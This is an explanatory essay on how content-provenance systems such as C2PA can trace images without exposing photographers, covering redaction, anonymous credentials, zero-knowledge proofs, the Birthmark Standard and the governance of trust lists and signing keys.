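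Evidence from older technology makes the prediction more credible. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell abruptly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Reading these articles was legal, and readers didn't have to give their names. The study can't rule out every other explanation for the fall, and it examined the effect of government surveillance rather than of companies requiring users to log in.

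From 2007, South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identity before posting, to reduce abuse and defamation. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular online services. The following year, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites, which did not have to verify identities.

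The checks for security researchers may work better than the Korean law because they apply only to the few people who want a dangerous tool, rather than to everyone who wants to post. But these users can also go elsewhere, since both security researchers and criminals can run an open-weight model at home instead of showing a passport.

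## Which technical designs let a system trace content without exposing people?

A newspaper that receives an anonymous photograph often does not need the photographer's name. It mainly needs to know that a camera took the picture and that nobody has altered it misleadingly, and perhaps that the sender belongs to a trusted agency. Several designs can establish these facts without revealing the name. The simplest are already in use, but many of them rely on a company keeping its promises. Designs that do not rely on such promises are mostly prototypes.

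### Leaving the name out

The easiest protection is to record nothing about who made the content. C2PA's core standard already works this way, and the EU's Code encourages companies to keep sensitive details out of their metadata. Neither a thief nor a court can then extract the maker's name, because no file or server contains it. However, the certificate, the time, the place and the name of the program may still reveal who the maker is.

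### Redaction and encryption

A photographer may want a full record for her archive and a shorter one for the public. Under the C2PA standard, an editing program can redact most assertions by deleting them or overwriting their contents with zeros. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers a list of the assertions' hashes, which stays in the file. The program must also record what it removed, so a reader can see that a thumbnail, for example, is missing. It may not redact the hash that binds the manifest to the picture. Redaction is easy and already works in practice. docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the documentation for an open-source C2PA library, includes sample code for it.

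The leftover hash can sometimes reveal what the program removed. Suppose the redacted assertion contained only a location to the nearest metre, and an investigator knows it lies in a town measuring 10 km by 10 km, which leaves 100 million possible locations. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. Adding a random number, called a salt, to the assertion before hashing prevents this, provided the program also deletes the salt. C2PA has supported salts since 2022.

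Redaction also leaves any copy in a manifest store untouched. To limit this risk, C2PA recommends that stores let creators decide which manifests the public can search.

Encryption hides an assertion from everyone who lacks the key. It could let an editor, but not the public, see where a photograph was taken. Police who obtain the key can see it too, so redaction is safer for information that nobody will need again.

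### One certificate per picture, or one for everybody

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google issues the Pixel 10's one-use certificates without asking for a user account. Security hardware in the phone proves that the request comes from a genuine device running a genuine camera app. Google says its certificate servers don't log network addresses. The phone also has its own protected clock, so it can time-stamp a picture offline. A time-stamp authority then has no log that could lead the police to the nurse's hospital.

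Lynch and Hanna tell users not to fear that "another person or Google" could link their pictures through these credentials. They are right about other people, but Google can recognise its own certificates, so the assurance about Google depends on its no-logging policy. A court could order the company to start keeping logs.

An agency could give all its photographers the same certificate, so that strangers learn only the agency's name. But if every camera contains the same signing key, a thief who extracts it from one camera can sign as the agency, and revoking the certificate would affect every photographer. The agency could instead keep the key on its own server and sign whatever its members upload, but it could then tell who sent each picture.

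Some people want to build a reputation without revealing their name. For example, an anonymous street artist can create a certificate and publish it on a website, so everyone can see that the same person signed all the pictures. This works under the current standard, but the certificate cannot prove that the artist belongs to any organisation.

### Checking on the reader's own device

Readers also leave traces when they look up a picture on a server. C2PA recommends that checking software calculate the picture's fingerprint on the reader's device and send only that. The server never receives the reader's copy, but if the fingerprint matches one already on file, it still reveals which picture the reader looked up.

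Users who download the whole list and search it on their own computers reveal nothing about the search. This is easy with a short list of revoked certificates, and a newsroom could even do it with a large registry of pictures. At 153 bytes per picture and a million new pictures a day, the registry would grow by about 56 GB a year.

### The Birthmark Standard

Those figures come from Ryan (2026), in *The Birthmark Standard*, which proposes a registry run by press freedom groups, fact-checkers and other journalism organisations. Its main idea is to divide knowledge between the camera's maker and the organisations that run the registry:

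1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture. It also encrypts a code derived from tiny manufacturing differences in its sensor, which only the maker can decrypt.
2. It sends both to servers run by journalism organisations.
3. The servers forward the encrypted code to the maker, which checks that it belongs to a genuine camera and signs an approval.
4. The servers publish the picture's hash in the registry, with the time rounded to ten minutes.

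The design, which is still a prototype, is meant to let the camera's maker identify the camera without having the picture, and to give the servers the picture's hash without identifying the camera. Ryan tested the steps on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and expects them to add less than a tenth of a second to each photograph.

As specified in February 2026, the design doesn't keep these facts separate. Along with the encrypted code, the maker receives a hash of the record that the servers are about to publish. Everything that goes into this hash later appears in the public registry. The maker can therefore hash each published record, look for a match among the hashes it has approved, and learn which camera took which picture. The maker could do this for a million pictures in a few seconds, without anyone else's help.

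Ryan used the program ProVerif to prove that the maker cannot make this connection. However, the model ProVerif checked leaves out the record's hash and has the maker receive only the encrypted code. Mixing a secret random number into the hash, and keeping that number out of the registry, would close the gap.

A sensor code does not name the camera's owner, but the camera's maker may be able to link the two. Ryan says that the maker's checking database would not connect codes to serial numbers, but concedes that its production records might. The maker holds both and may also know who bought or registered the camera. The servers can also reveal more than intended, because they verify each submission with the camera's public key. That key stays the same from picture to picture, so a server's operator can group one camera's pictures without knowing whose they are.

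The design also promises that a picture will stay verifiable after a social network compresses it, but compression usually changes the hash.

*Semantic Non-Assembly* (Ryan, June 2026), a follow-up, acknowledges more openly that the maker and a server can connect cameras to pictures if they collude by pooling their records. The paper's diagram still shows the maker signing a hash of the record, so the maker may be able to make this connection without the server.

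Ryan's model does not cover legal compulsion and relies instead on the organisations' rules. Under those rules, the organisations would publicly remove any operator that obeyed an order to break the separation. This protects people who take pictures afterwards, but not those whose records the operator has already handed over. A secret order might never come to light. Putting the maker and the servers in different countries would help, unless the countries' authorities cooperate.

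### Signing as a member of a group

Cryptography can hide a signer even from the organisation that vouches for them. In a group signature scheme, an agency publishes one public key for all its members and gives each member a different secret key. The public key verifies any member's signature, and outsiders cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same person. However, a manager usually holds an extra key that reveals the signer.

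An anonymous credential can work without such a key:

1. The agency signs a digital card that contains facts such as "member" and an expiry date, as well as a secret number known only to the photographer's device.
2. For each picture, the device creates a proof that it holds a valid card from the agency. The proof reveals only the facts that the photographer chooses to show.
3. The device ties the proof to the picture's hash, so nobody can attach it to another picture.
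4. The reader's software checks the proof with the agency's public key.

This is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. To see how that is possible, imagine numbers that are easy to lock and practically impossible to unlock, but can still be added while locked. A locked 2 plus a locked 3 makes a locked 5. Suppose the photographer's secret is 7 and everybody has the locked 7.

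Her device picks a random number, say 4, and publishes it locked. A checker then picks another number, say 3, and the device answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. The checker locks 25 and confirms that it matches the locked 4 plus three times the locked 7. A device that didn't know the secret could pass this check only by luck. But the answer doesn't reveal the secret, because a secret of 5 and a random number of 10 would also have produced 25.

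Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits. With a photograph, no checker is present to pick the 3, so the device calculates it from a hash that includes the picture, which ties the proof to that picture. The locked 7 would also identify the photographer if she used it every time, so an anonymous credential disguises both the 7 and the agency's signature differently for each picture.

Paquin considers BBS a leading candidate for such credentials. BBS is a signature scheme that the internet standards body IETF is working on. Paquin has built a prototype that ties a BBS credential to a C2PA file.

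However, adding an anonymous credential to today's manifests is not enough to protect the photographer's privacy. Paquin explains in *C2PA Signer Privacy*, an earlier draft of the analysis, that the standard requires an ordinary certificate signature over all the assertions, including the one containing the credential. The credential may show only that the signer belongs to the agency, but the certificate can still link the picture to the photographer's other work or let the certificate's issuer trace the picture.

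Paquin's second prototype addresses this by removing the certificate after the camera has signed the file in the normal way. A program replaces the signature and certificate with a zero-knowledge proof that the file was signed with a valid certificate from a trusted issuer. The table compares Paquin's four methods.

| Method | Can strangers link two pictures? | Can the issuer trace a picture? | Can today's software check it? |
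|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate | Yes, on purpose | There is no separate issuer | Yes, if it gets the certificate separately |
| New certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS credential as the signature | No | No | No |
| Proof that replaces the certificate | No | No | No |

### One photographer among 500

Suppose a photographer belongs to an agency with 500 members and signs a picture of a protest with a BBS credential instead of the ordinary certificate. A reader's software can verify that a member of the agency signed the picture and that nobody has changed it since. From the signature alone, neither the reader nor the agency has a better than one-in-500 chance of guessing which member signed it.

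An investigator may quickly be able to identify the member from the rest of the file, without breaking any cryptography. The manifest gives a city where nine members were working that week and a time when only four of them were on duty. Two of those four use the editing program listed in the manifest. The picture shows the square from a hotel balcony, and one of the two had posted a video from that hotel.

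The pixels can also identify the camera. Slight differences in sensitivity across a sensor leave a faint pattern in its pictures, which forensic analysts use to match a picture to a camera. The credential doesn't change the pixels, so anyone with enough of the photographer's published work could try to match a picture to the photographer's camera.

A badly designed credential can help identify its holder. If each member's card expires on the anniversary of the day they joined, the date might single somebody out. The agency should give everyone the same date, or have the device prove only that the card has not expired. Low adoption also makes the photographer easier to identify, since if only 20 of the 500 members have installed the software, the search narrows to those 20.

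The agency can hide most of these clues by redacting the place, rounding the time and having everyone use the same program. But an editor checking whether the picture shows this protest would then lack the place and the exact time.

### Proving a fact about hidden data

A photographer might instead prove roughly where she was. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, replace a redacted location with a proof that the location lies within a chosen distance of a public point, such as 50 km from a city centre. A laptop took 0.64 seconds to make each proof and about 0.2 seconds to check it. Each proof adds 768 bytes to the file.

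Awan and Collomosse warn that a service that answers repeated questions about a photo's hidden location would reveal it. If each answer halves the possible area, 20 answers can narrow a region of 10,000 square kilometres to a patch 100 metres square. The photographer should therefore choose one statement about the location and publish only that.

A more serious problem is that the statement Awan and Collomosse define for proof doesn't include the hash of the location that the camera signed. The proof shows only that whoever redacted the file knows a location inside the circle, and anyone can find one on a map. They rely on the hash left in the manifest to connect the proof to the signed location, but the proof would have to check that hash itself. This would take far more computation, because their location proof involves 334 small arithmetic conditions and checking one ordinary SHA-256 hash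 usually takes tens of thousands.

A related type of proof lets someone publish an edited photograph while keeping the original private. With ordinary Content Credentials, the reader has to trust the editing program that signs the new version. Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, removed the need for that trust, and Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, made the method practical on a laptop. Suppose the photographer wants to crop a bystander out of her picture:

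1. The camera signs a hash of the original.
2. The photographer crops the picture and keeps the original to herself.
3. Her computer proves that she has an original with a valid camera signature, and that cropping this original gives exactly the published picture.
4. The reader's software checks the proof against the published picture and never receives the original.

HyperVerITAS treats the picture as a list of numbers. The published picture equals *A* × original + *e*, where *A* describes which pixels to keep and *e* is a correction. If the original has four pixels, 12, 200, 35 and 90, and the crop keeps the middle two, then *A* has the rows (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and *e* is zero. Readers can see *A*, so they know which part of the frame is missing, but not what it showed.

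When a computer converts a picture to grey, it rounds each pixel's value, and the rounding error has to be accounted for. A value of 62.25, for example, becomes 62 with an error of 0.25. Many colours round to 62, but far fewer also leave an error of exactly 0.25. VerITAS publishes these errors, and Greiner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use them to reconstruct much of the original picture. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small.

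| Task | Time to make the proof | Memory | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerITAS, turning a 30-megapixel picture grey | About 13.6 minutes, with the signature part covering one of three colour channels | 75 to 120 GB | Server |
| HyperVerITAS, cropping a 33-megapixel picture | 6.6 minutes | 27 GB | Laptop |

These times are acceptable for an important news photograph, but not for every holiday picture. Ryan objects that a camera's processor would take seconds to minutes to make such a proof, which is too slow while somebody is shooting. But the photographer can make the proof later on a laptop. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents a lighter method, using signatures that stay valid after an image is cropped, but not after it is scaled, blurred or otherwise edited.

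HyperVerITAS is also a prototype, and so far handles only cropping and conversion to greyscale. The camera would have to use a special hash, because proving knowledge of the picture behind an ordinary hash takes too much computing when the picture is large. The proof hides the original picture but not the signer. The reader checks it against a public key, so if every camera has its own key, the key reveals which camera took the picture. To prevent this, the photographer would need to combine the proof with a method that hides the certificate.

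### Expelling somebody nobody can identify

Suppose one of the agency's 500 members signs an AI-generated picture of a massacre. The agency wants to expel that member, but it chose a system in which nobody can tell who signed what.

With a group signature, the manager could use the extra key to find out. The same key would reveal who took a genuine picture of police beating a demonstrator, and a court could demand the key or an intruder could steal it. The agency would again hold the information that anonymous signing was supposed to remove. For this reason, a news organisation in one of Paquin's scenarios doesn't want to be able to identify its photographers.

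The Birthmark Standard has the same difficulty. The February version blocks a dishonest camera by adding its sensor code to a list. But if nobody can connect a picture to a camera, as the design promises, nobody knows which code to add. The June version offers an optional lookup that restores the connection and divides it between four parties:

1. A governing server holds the number needed to read an encrypted log.
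2. The server that received the picture holds that log, which shows where the key to the relevant records is.
3. A second server holds the key and uses it to find the picture's transaction number.
4. The camera's maker finds this number on a public list and blocks the camera, without telling the others whose it is.

If somebody starts a lookup without permission, the governing server orders the makers to delete the connecting records for the whole period, nominally 30 days. The remaining records expire after three years. This design is much safer than a single key, but an attacker who controls the governing server can stop the deletion. Ryan acknowledges that once the lookup exists, the basic promise that nobody can attribute a picture to a camera no longer holds.

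Paquin's method replaces the certificate with a proof. The proof shows that the certificate was valid when the program made the proof, but hides the certificate's serial number. If the issuer later revokes the certificate, readers cannot tell which anonymous pictures are affected.

Credentials that expire after a week limit the damage without identifying anyone, but the agency still has to work out whose credential not to renew. It might do this by ordinary means, such as asking for the original files or talking to witnesses.

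Cryptographers have also found a way to expel a member without learning who it is. Every signature includes a tag calculated from the signer's secret and a fresh random number. The agency puts the tag from the fake on a blocklist, and every later signature must include a proof that the signer's secret did not produce that tag. The other 499 members can make this proof, but the culprit cannot. Intel has used a scheme with this feature so that its processors can prove they are genuine. Each signature takes more computation as the blocklist grows, and the method does not reveal earlier fakes by the same person.

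A blocklist can also be used against honest members. If a government forced the agency to add the tag from a genuine photograph, the photographer could no longer sign for the agency, even though the government never learned her name.

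## Who should control the keys, the registries and the power to shut off access?

A trust list, a registry or a chip licence, like the blocklist of anonymous signers, lets its lawful operator exclude people, and the operator can misuse that power without breaking any cryptography. Protection has to come from rules about who is in charge, how many people must agree to a decision and who can check it afterwards.

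### Who gets onto C2PA's trust list?

For several years, a company could join C2PA's interim trust list by doing little more than emailing a certificate, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026). C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. The replacement is part of a conformance programme that approves both certificate issuers and the products that may get certificates from them. Only a product, such as a camera or an editing program, can now sign a manifest.

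Applicants to C2PA's conformance programme sign a legal agreement with C2PA and explain how their products store keys and resist abuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. C2PA's steering committee governs the programme and a task force runs it. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a briefing on a talk by one of the programme's designers, says companies would at first vouch for their own compliance because C2PA had no way to audit them. C2PA planned to add independent assessment later.

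C2PA's steering committee consists almost entirely of large companies. An undated version of the C2PA charter, from the Joint Development Foundation, sets the annual fee for a seat at $27,000. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs three-quarters of the votes. Organisations can join for free as contributors, but contributors cannot vote on the committee's decisions.

The C2PA standard is free to use, and a company can get its product approved without joining C2PA. Certificate issuers set their own fees, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove, who runs the issuer SSL.com, asks who gets left out when the requirements rise. SSL.com offers approved products a free certificate for one year. This helps small developers, but they must first do the work of passing the assessment.

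### What a small newsroom needs

A newsroom can put its own publishing software through the programme, or buy approved software and add an identity assertion with its name. The certificate for the second option costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. Most of the expense comes from fitting the system into the newsroom's work. IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for the method it recommends.

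IPTC also keeps a list of verified news publishers, which every compliant checker of identity assertions must support. IPTC checks that an applicant publishes news but does not check whether the news is accurate. Under its December 2024 policy, IPTC had not fully opened applications and gave some priority to publishers whose identity was easy to prove. It said this might favour its own members. By July 2026 any news publisher could apply, subject to IPTC's approval.

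A publisher's listing lasts a year. IPTC can end it early for reasons such as false details or someone else using the certificate. The publisher usually gets up to 30 days to fix the problem, but may get none if safety is at risk. IPTC's policy doesn't provide for an appeal. Offending a government is not among the listed grounds, but IPTC's committee can vote to change the grounds.

A newsroom without credentials loses little today, but IPTC hopes that a missing record will eventually be enough to suggest that content may not be trustworthy. C2PA, by contrast, says that people should not dismiss content because it lacks a record. If IPTC's hope comes true, the people who keep these lists will have much more power over small publishers.

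This would also affect sources. IPTC advises publishers to delete the manifests from material they receive and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. The nurse's newspaper could protect her this way and still give readers a credential, but only if it can sign.

### Certificate issuers under state control

C2PA (2025) says that any organisation can have its certificate authority listed if it meets the published policy, so a state agency could qualify. A hostile agency could refuse certificates to products its government dislikes, or break the rules by certifying a program that signs fabricated pictures. Checking tools around the world would then show those pictures as trusted.

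Browser makers faced a similar case in 2015, when an Egyptian company used signing authority from CNNIC, a Chinese state body, to create unauthorised certificates for Google's websites. Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates within weeks. They acted because of what CNNIC had allowed, not because a state controlled it. Judging issuers by their conduct is better than banning state issuers, because a ban could exclude countries where the state runs the only qualified issuer, and a private company can also obey a secret order.

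Evidence of independence would still help. TikTok's *State-affiliated media* lists questions the company asks before it labels a news outlet, including whether the outlet has challenged the state in court. C2PA could ask issuers the same question.

Governments can also decide who must be on a list. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. A similar law for Content Credentials would give C2PA less control over who is on its list.

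Competing lists would limit the power of whoever keeps any one of them, much as a variety of AI providers limits the power of a censor. IPTC's first list was an optional addition to C2PA's, according to IPTC (2024). But approved checking tools must consult C2PA's list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains, so removal from that list does the most damage.

### Five keys out of seven

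Another way to limit power is to split a single decision between two organizations. IPTC's certificate policy requires IPTC to verify a publisher's identity and a separate company to issue the certificate. A fake newspaper needs approval from both, while either can block a real one. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, there is a 1% chance that both are corrupt and a 19% chance that at least one is. Splitting the decision therefore makes wrongful admission much less likely, but wrongful exclusion more likely, than if one organization decided alone.

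A larger group can do better because not everyone has to agree. Engineers can split a signing key among seven holders so that any five can use it together. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, uses a five-of-seven arrangement among people from different countries to protect the backup of one of the internet's most important keys.

Suppose each of the seven is corrupt with an independent probability of 10%. The chance that at least five are corrupt is

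21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018, or about 0.02%.

The three terms cover the cases where exactly five, six and seven holders are corrupt, and 21 is the number of ways to choose five people from seven. If each holder is instead unavailable 10% of the time, the group cannot act when three or more are missing, which happens about 2.6% of the time.

| Holders who must agree | Enough are corrupt to misuse the key | Too few are available to use it |
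|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

The number of keyholders who must agree should depend on the decision. Permanently removing a newspaper from a list can wait until five agree. A stolen key needs a faster response, so the rules could let two keyholders suspend it for 48 hours and require five to extend the suspension.

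All these figures are valid only if the holders fail independently, which they would not if one government can compel them all. If there is a 2% chance of this, the risk of misuse rises from 0.02% to just over 2%. Adding more holders in the same country would not reduce this risk. A flaw in software that all seven holders use would have a similar effect.

Spreading the seven key holders across countries helps. If no country has more than two, the holders must be in at least four countries, and no government could use the key or block its use alone. Governments can still cooperate, though, and a company may obey a foreign government's order because it has staff or money in that country. The same problems affect plans to share control of chip updates or to divide the power to trace an anonymous picture.

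Most members of C2PA's steering committee are American companies. IPTC listed seven among the ten members in early July 2026, and TikTok joined that month. If all 11 can vote, a contested decision needs nine votes. The US government could not then force a decision through by ordering the seven to vote for it, but any three members could block one, including a change to a bad rule.

### Do public logs and legal limits restrain abuse?

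Dividing a key among several holders doesn't protect anyone if the holders willingly agree to something harmful. Outsiders then need a way to see the decision, challenge it or wait for it to expire. Other fields have tried the main safeguards, with mixed results.

Website certificates provide the best example of a public log. Major browsers now expect new certificates to appear in logs that anyone can search and nobody can secretly rewrite. In 2015 these logs revealed that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created a certificate for Google's website without permission. The logs did not prevent this first offence, but they exposed it. Investigators later found many more problems, and by late 2018 Google's Chrome browser had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates. A tracing registry could publish every rule change in full. For individual lookups, it should publish only the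 number and the legal grounds, since a list of names would expose the people traced.

A law that limits what data can be used for can hold even under strong pressure. German law allows data from the country's lorry toll system to be used only for the toll, and bars the police from using it. When a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles over several years, investigators had to set up their own number-plate readers, which led to an arrest in 2013. The law protected other drivers' records but probably delayed the arrest. In Singapore, by contrast, ministers had merely promised that data from a Covid contact-tracing system would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police access to seven categories of serious crime.

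Expiry dates force legislators to look at a power again, but they may just renew it. Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was originally due to expire in 2005. Congress extended it several times while most of the public knew nothing about the collection. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the next deadline, in June 2015, helped produce a law that ended bulk collection. The deadline worked once people knew what was being renewed, so an expiry date is much more useful alongside a public log.

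Some of the clearest figures on independent audits come from the FBI, which may search foreign intelligence collected under another US law, Section 702, for information about Americans. Justice Department audits found improper searches, including some about protesters and political donors, and a court that supervises the programme demanded improvements. The FBI changed its software's default settings and required more approvals. By official counts, its searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to under 120,000 in 2022 and about 57,000 in 2023. These counts include proper searches, so they don't show how much abuse stopped. The auditors weren't fully independent, since they belonged to the same department as the FBI, and the court's power over the programme probably gave their findings more weight.

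Auditors can miss serious problems. The Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar had passed its audits before hackers used its systems in 2011 to create false certificates that exposed Google users in Iran. A programme that begins with companies vouching for themselves offers even less protection.

The US no-fly list shows what happens without proper notice and appeal. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on the list. Ibrahim had to sue, and the case lasted until 2014. That year another court found the appeal process unconstitutional in a case brought by 13 people, and the government then told seven of them that they were not on the list. A hearing can correct mistakes only if people know about the decision and someone other than the original decision-maker hears the case.

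News outlets in the EU have gained a similar protection. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which sets a standard for certifying outlets, says very large platforms must give certified outlets notice and a fast appeal before removing their content. There is little evidence yet of how well this works. C2PA's charter offers weaker protection because the chairperson and the steering committee hear appeals against the committee's own decisions.

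### How C2PA listed and scored the harms

C2PA began looking for possible abuses before it published the first version of its standard. Its harms modelling asks how a system could hurt people when it works as intended as well as when somebody misuses it. A task force that WITNESS co-chairs adapted methods from Microsoft and from BSR, a group that advises companies on human rights. It worked in three stages:

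1. List who will use the system, for what, and who else it will affect.
2. Describe how each group could come to harm, look for evidence from similar technology, and score the harm.
3. Match the harm with a change to the specification, advice to companies, or action elsewhere, such as lobbying against a bad law.

In its June 2024 table, C2PA (2024) scores each harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and effect on vulnerable groups. For example, it scores a law that forces journalists to identify themselves "high" on everything except likelihood, which it scores "moderate". As evidence, it cites the spread of laws against fake news that already require journalists to register.

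C2PA's task force rated seven harms "high" in every column of its table. They include readers distrusting media without credentials, small publishers falling into a second tier of trust, and people having no way to contest a wrong result. None of the seven is mainly about surveillance, so a critic who looked only at privacy would miss the harms C2PA rated worst. But the task force set the scores through an internal process and attached no probabilities to them, so they are useful for deciding what to discuss first but not for calculating risk.

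C2PA listed its existing and possible remedies in December 2021. Several were features of the specification, though the assessment may not have prompted them. A watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored manifest is optional and must not replace the hash in the file. Records stay in the file where possible, so people can read them without contacting a server. People who could not get a certificate from an issuer were allowed to make their own.

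In 2024, version 2.0 largely reversed the last of these by requiring a certificate from a listed issuer for a "trusted" result. C2PA admits that this may create barriers for smaller organisations and individuals. The change made sense for security, because a list that almost anyone can join does little to stop forgers, but it also made one of the seven worst-rated harms more likely.

Much of the privacy protection was only advice, including the guidance on consent and the recommendations to show creators what a manifest will contain and let them delete it from manifest stores. Tampering received firmer treatment. According to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), the programme turns selected risks into requirements that companies must meet, and Trust over IP says that its risk assessment focused on tampering. A product with a careless default for names may therefore still pass.

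### WITNESS's five lessons

WITNESS joined C2PA when it formed in 2021. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, draw five lessons from the group's part in the work:

- A standards body should write human rights into its governing rules. WITNESS helped to draft C2PA's principles, which Gregory had quoted in 2021 as requiring a review of every specification for possible abuse. It could then cite them in technical arguments instead of debating basic values each time.
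- Civil society groups need a guaranteed place and enough money to use it. WITNESS got in early and already had expertise, which few groups can match.
- Assessing harms helps, but it has to continue as the technology changes. WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.
- Guidance documents matter even though companies can ignore them, because they influence how companies build products and help outsiders understand the standard.
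- Oversight has to continue after publication, when companies decide what people will actually use.

For the last of these, WITNESS proposes a body independent of C2PA, the companies and the certificate issuers. If a product met the technical rules but violated human rights, as the program that attached the filmmaker's name did, the body could recommend revoking its certificate. In June 2025 the proposal was still a concept. The body would itself have power over who can publish with credentials, so it would need the limits WITNESS suggests, including a public charter, members from many countries and a right of appeal.

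### Legitimacy without power

Critics can argue that this kind of participation helps the companies more than the public, because C2PA can point to a human rights group on its task force while its steering committee makes the decisions and the most important safeguards stay optional. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory partly agree. They warn that companies can use guidance documents to suggest that they have dealt with human rights concerns when they have changed nothing. They also could not yet say whether C2PA would prioritize the remedies in its harms assessment.

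Another drawback is that the charter requires members to get approval from the steering committee or the working group concerned before publicly disclosing what they learn in meetings. A group that loses an argument there may therefore be unable to tell the public exactly how it lost.

But WITNESS has gained something from taking part. In the assessment WITNESS led, C2PA acknowledged that governments might use its system for surveillance, and the World Privacy Forum cites that admission in its critical review. WITNESS was also still able to publish its July 2026 study of surveillance risks while a member. An outside group could have written such a study, but probably with less knowledge of how the standard works.

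The critics are right that WITNESS has influence rather than power. But leaving would not give it more power, and the companies would go on writing the standard without it. It would do better to make its participation depend on specific changes, such as the right to publish a dissent and an independent body whose recommendations C2PA must answer in public.
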